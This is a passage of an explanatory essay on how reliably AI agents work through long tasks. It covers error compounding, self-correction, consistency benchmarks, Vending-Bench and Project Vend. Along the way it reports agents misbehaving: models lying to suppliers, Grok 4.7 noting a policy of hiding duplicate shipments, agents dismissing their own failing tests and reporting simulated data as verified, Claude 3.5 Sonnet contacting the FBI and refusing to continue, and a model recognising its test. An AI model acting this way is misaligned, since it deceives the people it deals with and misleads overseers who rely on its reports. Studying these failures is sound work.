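Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the risk of failure changes during it. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long, so the horizon for two successes should be half the horizon for one. It should be less than half if risk falls during a task, and more than half if risk rises. Zhao applied this test to the repeated runs that METR has published and found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's original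 data, including GPT-5, the runs pointed to rising risk. Zhao also cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, in which the horizon for one success was about 2.3 or 2.4 times as long as the horizon for four successes out of four. With constant risk, it would be four times as long.

The evidence does not yet establish that agents get worse as they work through a task. In METR's newer data, the result disappears when Zhao includes only tasks that people have been timed doing. The result also depends on repeated runs being independent. Even if it is right, the cause may be that errors build up within each task, or that longer tasks are harder for an agent per minute of human time. Someone would have to test the same task at several lengths to find out which.

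The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed METR's horizons with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. With GPT-5's half-life, a constant risk of failure per minute of human time would mean failing 1% of 2-minute tasks and 14% of 30-minute tasks. GPT-5's measured 80% horizon of 25 minutes is also in this range, where a small change in success rate could correspond to a large change in task length. The estimates also depend on the fitting procedure. In Zhao's own fit to METR's data, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be about 29% of its 50% horizon, which is much closer to Ord's original prediction than METR's figures are.

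The estimates differ little at 50% but greatly at the success rates that unattended work may need. For GPT-5, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes, and the Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6 gives about seven seconds. According to Ord, the data fit the Weibull curve and METR's own curve about equally well, yet the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, though it expects high-reliability horizons to grow at a similar rate to the others. So a forecast that goes from a 50% horizon to agents that need no supervision depends heavily on a part of the curve that nobody has measured.

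### When the plan is already correct

METR's tasks mix planning, knowledge and execution, so a failure could come from any of them. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only execution could go wrong. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to a set of common five-letter words. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 17 and "river" is −40, the correct answers are 17 and then −23. The named words served as the plan, and the dictionary supplied all the knowledge the model needed.

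They first tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, without letting them reason before answering. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could do a single step nearly as well. Accuracy fell as the task went on. If it had stayed constant, a 50% success rate at 15 turns would mean an accuracy of about 95% per step, noticeably lower than on the first turn.

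Sinha and colleagues tested two possible causes of the drop in accuracy, the growing length of the conversation and the mistakes in it. They rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely cause is that models learn mainly by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

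Larger models handled longer tasks better but were no less prone to self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns contained no errors, but their accuracy still fell when those turns did contain errors.

Letting the model reason first removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to think before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of a plausible continuation. Or the models may have used the history less, since the scaffold removed their earlier reasoning and they didn't refer to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason, but telling them to check their work helped only partly.

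Reasoning also let models do far more in one go. In a further test, the researchers gave all the words at once and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, the large model DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four words. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. The other results were:

| Model | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|
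| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If the simple formula holds here, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 2,000. The two models' step accuracy differed by only 0.04 percentage points, but GPT-5 could handle a list five times as long.

This is some of the best evidence for the claim that errors shrink as reasoning improves. It also answers a common argument against reasoning models. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues claimed in 2025 that such models give only an "illusion of thinking", because they eventually fail when a puzzle gets longer. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models in those experiments followed the correct plan for many steps before making a mistake, so they failed at executing the plan. Similarly, an engineer who sees an agent abandon a good migration plan at batch 212 can't conclude that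 it never understood the plan.

The experiment supports the belief less well in other respects. The task was to add up a list, and an agent with tools would use a calculator for that. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient, because real tasks offer many possible actions and more than one good plan. They also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. Roughly 20% of the failures on general-assistant tasks looked like self-conditioning, as did 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household, though they admit such judgements are subjective.

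The researchers scored each turn by whether the model added the right amount, even if the running total was already wrong. A reasoning model could therefore make one mistake, do every later sum correctly and still finish with the wrong answer. Self-conditioning can't explain a run's first mistake, because there are no earlier mistakes to imitate. It matters afterwards, when the agent may need all its accuracy to correct the error.

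### Failures that cluster

If one mistake makes the next more likely, mistakes will cluster. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, reviewed 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks and concluded that independent errors are a "useful null model", not an established law. They cite a study of programming agents in which signs of strain appeared in a run before it failed, so the risk at any moment depended on what had happened earlier in the run. In another study, agents often found the right part of a program but failed at the next stage.

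In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over a very long period. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed into what the researchers call a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. These meltdowns weren't clearly related to how full the model's context window was, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain them. Most runs ended either well or very badly, with fewer middling results than a steady accumulation of small errors would produce.

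For the same average error rate, an agent completes more tasks if its errors are concentrated in a few runs. Suppose each task has 100 steps and the average error rate is 1% per step. If the errors are spread evenly, 37% of runs succeed. Now suppose that nine runs in ten have an error rate of only 0.1%, while the tenth goes wrong early and makes errors on about 9% of its steps. The average is still 1%, but 81% of runs succeed. Predicting this agent's success rate from its average step accuracy would therefore give a figure that is far too low.

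Whether such an agent is safer to leave alone depends on whether anyone can spot the bad run. If signs of trouble appear before failure, a monitoring program could stop the run and start again, and the agent would be much more useful than you would expect from its average. Without such signs, the company gets nine good nights and then one in which many things go wrong together. Chen and colleagues say that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what sets off these breakdowns, and that no tested theory accounts for all the patterns. They relied on one person and a set of keyword rules to sort the papers, so their review is a better guide to what researchers have reported than to how common each pattern is.

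### Fifteen models on repeated tasks

Most tests run an agent once per task and report the share it gets right, which doesn't show whether it would succeed on the same task again. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran 15 models five times on every task in two sets. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first set, GAIA, has 165 problems for a general assistant that can browse the web and work with files. The second, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

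They also reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. From all this they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Dimension | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
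| Robustness | Whether it still succeeds when conditions change | Tool faults, changes of format, rewording |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its results | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them |
| Safety | How much harm its failures do | How often it breaks a rule, how serious the breach is |

Outcome consistency equals (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is an agent's success rate on a task. Suppose two agents handle ten kinds of refund request, and both are right 80% of the time. The first agent succeeds in four runs out of five on every kind. Its score is (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, and if the same request comes in five days in a row, the agent has only a 33% chance of getting all five right. The second agent always succeeds at eight kinds and always fails at two, so its score is 1.

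Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years of releases, while accuracy improved much more. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, possibly because τ-bench's customer service tasks are more structured and offer fewer ways to go wrong. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than non-reasoning ones, though they gained more in accuracy than in reliability.

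Most models coped well with broken tools and rearranged data, problems that would have troubled Shakey's successors. Rewording a request caused more trouble, though the effect varied a lot between models. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious breaches were rare. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was still the most common violation.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All four were much more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability did not improve nearly as fast. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

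The researchers also had to fix their own tests. Agents had been able to find GAIA's answers in a file on the same computer or on public websites, and a missing piece of software had made them fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Because such a fault causes the same failure every time, it makes an agent look more consistent as well as less capable. The study still has only two sets of tasks, with one scaffold for each, and uses a language model to judge safety. Where possible, the researchers also turned off the randomness in how models choose words, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

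### Whether accuracy brings consistency with it

Someone who expects fast autonomy can reply that reliability needs no separate attention, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so the problem will disappear as models approach 100% accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for a perfect agent but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder tests.

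Under their formula, outcome consistency at any given accuracy is lowest when every task has the same success rate, and an agent with an overall accuracy of *a* can't score below (2*a* − 1)². At 80% accuracy that minimum is 0.36, so two equally accurate agents can differ widely in consistency. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, which leaves little room for such differences. The objection is therefore correct about agents that succeed nearly always, but the best agent in the Princeton tracker succeeds 80% of the time.

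The tracker's scores support the objection more than its summary does. The four agents with accuracies between 75% and 80% have outcome consistencies between 0.81 and 0.87, while the six with accuracies between 44% and 62% score between 0.55 and 0.73. The least accurate agent, which succeeds 17% of the time, scores 0.80 because it fails most tasks every time. Consistency seems to be lowest for agents with middling accuracy and to rise again as accuracy improves.

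This also makes the slow growth in overall reliability less surprising. Weak models get credit for failing predictably, so the score starts high and has little room to climb. The lowest-ranked agent scores 0.69 and the highest 0.87, which closes more than half of the gap to a perfect score. On a long task, the remaining gap may well matter more than the gain. The score averages quite different things, so it is not an error rate.

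How much reliability an agent needs depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues note that programming assistants spread widely despite their faults because a person reviews what they write. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably can be a good assistant to a person and still be a bad replacement for that person. Even a fairly unreliable agent could work mostly alone if it could identify which of its results to pass to a person.

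Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures has improved less than their accuracy. Discrimination measures how often an agent was more confident about a success than about a failure when the two are compared in pairs, so guessing would score 0.5. The tracker's most accurate agent fails one task in five and scores 0.54, so its stated confidence barely helps identify which tasks it failed. The best score in the tracker, 0.75, would let a firm catch some of the failures, but a person would also have to check many sound results.

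## Whether agents notice and repair their mistakes

An agent has to notice a mistake before it can fix it, so an agent that is almost as confident when it fails as when it succeeds will struggle to repair its failures. Recovery takes four steps: detecting that something is wrong, finding the cause, undoing the effects and resuming the plan.

The loading tool timed out on batch 212 of the overnight migration. Suppose all thousand records had arrived before the connection dropped. The agent sees only the timeout and loads the batch again, so the new database now holds a thousand duplicate customer records. The agent continues to batch 230 and then has a chance to compare the totals.

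| Step | What the agent should do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | See that the total is 1,000 too high | It skips the comparison, or puts the difference down to a bad count in the old system |
| Locate | Trace the extra records to the second loading of batch 212 | It blames batch 230, the last one it loaded |
| Undo | Delete one copy of each duplicate | It deletes both copies, or the new system has already emailed every customer twice |
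| Resume | Continue from batch 231 | It restarts from batch 213 and duplicates 18 more batches |

The agent has to get all four steps right. If it succeeds at each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it repairs about 66% (0.9⁴) of its mistakes. It also has to decide for itself what to check, because it has no equivalent of the statements that PLANEX tested after each of Shakey's actions.

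### Why repair can matter more than avoidance

If an agent makes errors at a rate of *e* per step and repairs a share *r* of them before they do damage, its rate of unrepaired errors is *e*(1 − *r*) per step. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. The table uses *e* = 2%.

| Share repaired | Surviving errors per step | Success on 100 steps | Steps at 50% success |
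|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 13% | about 34 |
| 0.66 | 0.68% | 51% | about 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 82% | about 346 |

In the formula, repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. Repair matters more in practice because some errors are unavoidable. Even a perfect reasoner might guess wrong about batch 212, but it could find out afterwards. LeCun's argument that errors must compound is also much weaker if agents repair them.

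The formula slightly overstates the benefit of repair, because repairs take steps too. If each repair takes ten steps, the 100-step job grows to about 125 steps and the chance of success falls from 82% to 78%. The share *r* is also an average over different kinds of mistakes. An agent might repair nearly all its typing errors and none of its misunderstandings, which usually do more harm.

Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, estimated how often Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, makes errors and how often it repairs them. A stronger model judged its runs on two sets of tool-use tasks. About 19.5% of steps contained an error, and the agent later repaired 18.7% of those, leaving unrepaired errors in nearly 16% of steps. On the simulated customer service tasks, it corrected every error in only 3.4% of the runs that contained any. Larger models surely do better, but *r* here was about 0.19,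 far below 0.9.

### Other people's errors and one's own

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) recounts that asking a model to try could make its results worse, because it sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. The result left open whether the models lacked the knowledge to see their errors or had it and failed to use it.

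*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. In one version the user states that 1 + 1 is 3, and in the other the model's own answer begins that way. A model that corrects the user's error but not its own has the knowledge to correct both. Tsui defines the blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of the model's accuracy after its own error to its accuracy after the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced that average by 89%.

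Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which Tsui attributes to their training data. The typical example in the usual training sets for chat models contains no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". In two sets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contains between 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui trained an ordinary model on 5,306 examples from one of these sets, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Nearly all the examples were non-mathematical while the test was mathematical, so the model had probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than more arithmetic.

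However, Tsui had planted these errors. When the models saw real errors made by models, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4% to 11% of them. They may have been unable to catch many of the others no matter who had made them, so the blind spot probably explains a small part of what goes wrong in ordinary use.

Reasoning training also seems to help models correct their reasoning more than it helps them correct actions they have already taken. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted one tool fault in each of several multi-step tasks and compared three reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families. The reasoning models treated the faulty result as a problem 9 percentage points less often, but they changed their next action 10 points more often and recovered about equally often. The study covered only three pairs, none of them current leading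 models, so it can't settle how reasoning affects recovery in general. It does give a reason not to assume that more reasoning makes a model more likely to notice faults.

Li and Cai cite a similar result from ReflecTool-Bench, where agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising errors from outside. Agents do catch some of their own mistakes in real work. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person and several AI agents ran X-ray experiments together, and 16% to 29% of all corrections came from the lead agent catching its own error, though that figure excludes errors nobody caught.

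### How long errors survive

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced HORIZON in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. The benchmark lengthens tasks by adding subtasks the agent can't skip. They collected more than 3,100 runs by models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. Success held up fairly well at first and then collapsed. It collapsed after very few added subtasks on websites, and later on operating systems and databases. The robot's success fell steeply almost at once.

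If errors were independent and nobody repaired them, success would fall fastest at the start, so success that holds steady and then collapses suggests that problems build up during a task. This evidence is imprecise because the benchmark counts subtasks, which can contain different numbers of steps. One of the benchmark's seven failure types is an early mistake that spreads, as when an agent forgets to exclude deleted records from a table and every later analysis that uses it produces figures that are too high. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to solve such problems. But they compared models of roughly the same generation, so their results can't show how fast the problems shrink from one generation to the next.

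Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors to their origin in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The earliest error that led to the failure typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway. In one of those 19, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported gyms at those distances as verified.

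An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents replanned their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so they soon hit the same problem again. This is weaker evidence that agents can't repair their mistakes than it seems, because the sample contains only failed runs, and a run in which the agents had removed the error would probably have succeeded. A language model labelled the runs, which other researchers had released in 2025, and no person has systematically checked its labels.

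The study also asked which controls could have reached each error:

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| Fixing the task's terms and limits at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the real environment before acting | 43% |
| Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error | 37% |

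These scores are judgements based on the records, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. Restoring an earlier state scores lowest because in 56 runs the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of current programming agents, avoids the bias towards failed runs. It tested ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 tasks in which a software feature grows over two to ten stages. Each agent built on its own earlier code, and nobody told it whether a stage had passed the hidden tests. The agents passed 63% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. Opus 5.5 did best, passing 84% of first stages and completing 49% of whole features.

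In 95% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed in 50 stages and repaired the error in 34 of them, so detection was a much bigger obstacle than repair. These counts leave out errors that an agent fixed before finishing a stage, so the overall repair rate must be higher. The agents' own tests helped little. In 321 of the 367 cases where an agent's final test failed, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. In only 23 of those 321 cases had the agent run the same test on the starting code to check.

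### Going back and starting again

Agents do much better when something else detects their failures. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold that saves the agent's files and context at every decision. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier decision, and the scaffold restores the files and context from that point and adds a note on what went wrong. The scaffold raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62% to 88% on 82 long engineering tasks.

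In one of these tasks, a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, had to repair an astronomy software library and catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. The agent ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six with valid images. Without the AgentRewind scaffold, it later made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that started over recovered the originals but lost its finished repairs to the library. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs and changed the setting.

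Without the note, GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 51%, below that of an agent that couldn't go back at all, probably because the restored agent tended to repeat its mistake. Leaving the old context in place reduced the success rate to 66%. Restoring the context removes the failed attempt, including errors that the model might otherwise imitate.

After each submission, the testing program identified the first requirement the agent had failed, so these results provide little evidence about whether agents can notice mistakes on their own. The scaffold also restores only files, so it can't recall an email or reverse a payment.

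Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied actions with effects outside the agent's own files in *UndoBench*. They ran each workflow twice, once normally and once with a tool fault, and counted recoveries only where the normal run had succeeded, to separate recovery from competence at the task. Despite its name, the benchmark does not test whether agents can undo their own mistakes. The scaffold also prescribed how to retry.

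Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed about 79% of the normal runs. When a fault struck before the tool had changed anything, retrying recovered 78% of the runs. When the tool had made the change but the confirmation was lost, retrying recovered only 21%, and it produced duplicates, such as a second charge, in 58% of all trials. On the four workflows where a fault could interrupt a change halfway, simple retries never worked.

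The researchers then changed the tools so that the server recognised a repeated request and ignored it. Recovery from a lost confirmation rose to 97% with the same models. An agent could not have worked out through better reasoning alone whether an unconfirmed request had gone through, but better reasoning might have led it to check before trying again. Checking first recovered 75% of runs on the four workflows where the researchers tested it, against 43% for plain retrying.

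### Missing training or missing signals

Agents may recover poorly from mistakes because they get little practice at it. Developers often reward only the final result, so an agent that repairs a bad mistake and then fails for another reason gets no reward for the repair. If so, more suitable training should fix the problem.

ReflectPO directly tests whether agents notice and repair their mistakes. Li and Cai looked for runs of the same task that began identically but ended differently, and for runs that looped. A stronger model wrote a hint about what had gone wrong, and the agent resumed from a saved state with the hint. Training then removed the hint and rewarded the agent's new actions according to how much they improved on the original run's result.

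Ordinary reinforcement learning had reduced Qwen3-8B's errors but barely changed the share it repaired. ReflectPO raised that share by only another 2.5 percentage points, to just over a fifth. The average task score rose from 41.3 with ordinary training to 45.4 with ReflectPO, but nearly half of that gain came from a better way of assigning credit to individual actions, which involves no practice at recovery. This is only weak evidence for the training explanation, at least for small models.

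Kraishan cites a much larger effect from PALADIN, which trained agents on runs with planted tool errors and raised their recovery rate from 24% to 90%. The effect may be larger because tool errors often come with a message. In Kraishan's own experiment, agents treated a fault as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 27% of trials where the tool worked properly. These results favour the other explanation, that agents fail to recover because they get no signal that they should.

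In Kraishan's *When Tools Lie* (2026), a pilot with 31 mathematics problems, agents always recovered from a corrupted tool result when the scaffold forced them to reconsider it, but often skipped the check when it was optional. Telling them to check every result made no difference. The problems were easy enough to solve without the tool, so a forced check may achieve less on harder work.

Missing signals don't fully explain these failures either. The programming agents had the specifications and dismissed their own failing tests, and most of the 95 failed runs contained evidence that the agents ignored. Engineers can add the missing signals to many tools without waiting for better models, as with the repeated-request fix. But agents have to be trained to act on evidence they already have, and the effects of that training have so far ranged from slight to very large.

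Both remedies miss some errors. An agent that misreads the migration's "last contact" column sees no error message. If the training program checks only the record totals, the agent also earns the full reward, so further practice would teach it to treat the misreading as correct.

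## Whether agents can hold to a goal for days or weeks

Suppose the company is happy with the overnight migration and asks the agent to move its other thirty databases over six weeks. The agent has to remember the state of the work, such as which databases are finished and which ones staff are still using. It has to keep to the original goal of moving every record safely, even when a manager complains on day ten that the work is slow. It should also learn from each database, the way an engineer who had found withdrawn permissions in one "last contact" column would check that column first in the next database.

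An agent can manage one of these and fail at the others. It might keep perfect records while drifting towards pleasing the manager, or hold to the goal but rediscover the same odd column thirty times. Chen and colleagues similarly warn against confusing the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and whether information lasts from one session to the next. A model with a large context window may still start every session without any information from the previous one.

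### What an agent carries from one day to the next

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally freeze the weights when they release a model, so an agent's work doesn't change the model it runs on. Whatever the agent learns from that work exists only as text, and the context window limits how much text it can use at once. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which a model runs a simulated business for a year, one run produces 60 to 100 million tokens. A window of a million tokens would hold 1% to 2% of that. Longer windows also cost more to run, and a long history can reduce accuracy.

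Scaffolds such as Codex's put the user's instructions in every prompt, so the goal is less likely to drop out of the context window. By the third week, though, those instructions may be a few hundred words among hundreds of thousands from emails, error messages and the agent's own remarks, all of which influence what the model writes next.

Engineers work around these limits with more text, without changing the model's weights. They can have the scaffold compact the history, as Codex does, but each new summary is partly a summary of the last one. If a fact has a 95% chance of surviving each rewriting, it has only a 36% chance of surviving twenty. A notes file avoids this decay, provided the agent writes down the right things and reads them later. Engineers can also divide the job among a team of agents. Each helper works in a fresh context and sends the lead agent a short report, so the lead's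 window fills slowly, but the lead doesn't see anything the report leaves out.

### A vending machine that sells itself out

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tried to isolate persistence by making every step of a long job easy. Their agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email, waits a few days for delivery, has a helper agent stock the machine, and sets prices. Another model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the price, weekday, season and weather. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can keep unlimited notes. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

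They ran each model five times and had one person play for five hours. The score is cash plus the value of unsold stock.

| Player | Average score | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day the context filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | Still selling on day 67 | Not applicable |
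| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more than twice as much as the person, but it sold nothing in its worst run. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered while the goods were still on their way, so its attempts to fill the machine failed. It also mistook the rule about unpaid fees for one about days without sales. It declared the business closed, and when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. It answered every later prompt to continue by insisting that the business no longer existed.

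Most collapses began when the agent took the expected delivery date as proof of delivery, although the goods came later that day. Checking the stock again in the afternoon would have solved the problem, so the collapses are as much evidence about error recovery as about persistence. They weren't always permanent. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run gave up, produced hundreds of useless messages, then noticed the date on a delivery email and began selling again.

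Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling 86 days before its window filled, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse than agents that could see less.

This shows that a growing prompt was not the whole cause, but it is weaker evidence that forgetting played no part. Nine averages are a small sample, and seven of the nine models stopped selling only after the context window had filled and the agent had begun to lose its earliest history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never looked one up, so its notes could not have made up for what it lost.

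### The later scores

The AI testing company Andon Labs, where Backlund and Petersson work, made the second version harder. Some suppliers cheat, deliveries run late, trusted wholesalers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The company also gave the agents better tools for notes and reminders, and it scores them on their bank balance after a year. According to a slide from its talk at AI Engineer (2026), an industry conference, a run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with about 75 for a typical task in two well-known programming tests.

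GPT-6 Astra leads the ranking with an average of $15,515, give or take $1,074, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no decline. Models have improved very fast. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.3 made $35 and Grok 4.7, four versions later, made $10,537. On this test, the best models mostly no longer break down partway through, although the better note-taking tools may be part of the reason.

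Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times as much as Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. Much of the gap probably comes from bargaining and choosing suppliers, which an agent can do badly all year without ever losing track of its work.

For the same reason, a low score needn't mean poor persistence. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November 2026. The model recognised the test, recalled details from the original paper, and correctly suspected that bankrupt suppliers and unhappy customers were part of the set-up, but it also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. High scores are also hard to interpret, because several leading models lied to suppliers. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, so a good memory can also preserve bad habits.

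Other researchers have built similar tests. *AutoVend* (2026) lists five recent ones set in online shops or a supermarket, and itself tests agents that run vending machines at several sites.

### Project Vend and other real shops

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the idea in a real office by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, run a small shop for Anthropic's staff. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system, while people did the physical work.

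The shop lost money over about a month. Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused some improper ones, but it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes. It was offering them again within days, even though it had the goal in its instructions and had drawn the right conclusion.

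Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. It had switched to newer models, given Claudius proper records of customers and stock, and added a second agent as chief executive. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic thought that fixed procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer, had helped more than the chief executive, which was easily swayed by the same kinds of persuasion. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that several changes were made at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. If the procedures accounted for most of the improvement, people supplied part of what Claudius should have learned from its first month.

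Customers with time to experiment still caused problems. At the *Wall Street Journal*, two agents serving as shopkeeper and chief executive bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. Reporters also persuaded them to give away the shop's stock. Simulated customers don't experiment like this, which is one reason simulated scores overstate how well an agent would do in an office.

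The newest results with real money are poor. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report on a shop that Andon Labs had handed to an AI, with no customers and steady losses. In December, Andon Labs published MMM-Bench, in which three leading models each ran five new businesses of their own invention. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and email, and people were not allowed to help. The figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* work out as follows:

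| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Astra came first by spending little. It had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion based more on pessimism than on data. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar result from September, when seven models each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything, and almost all chose to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

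These losses don't show that the agents lost track of their goals. Three days is very little time to start a profitable business, most people would fail too, and neither experiment had a human comparison. The sleeping is stronger evidence that the agents didn't hold to their goals, because that requires continuing to work towards a goal, not just remembering it.

### Goal drift

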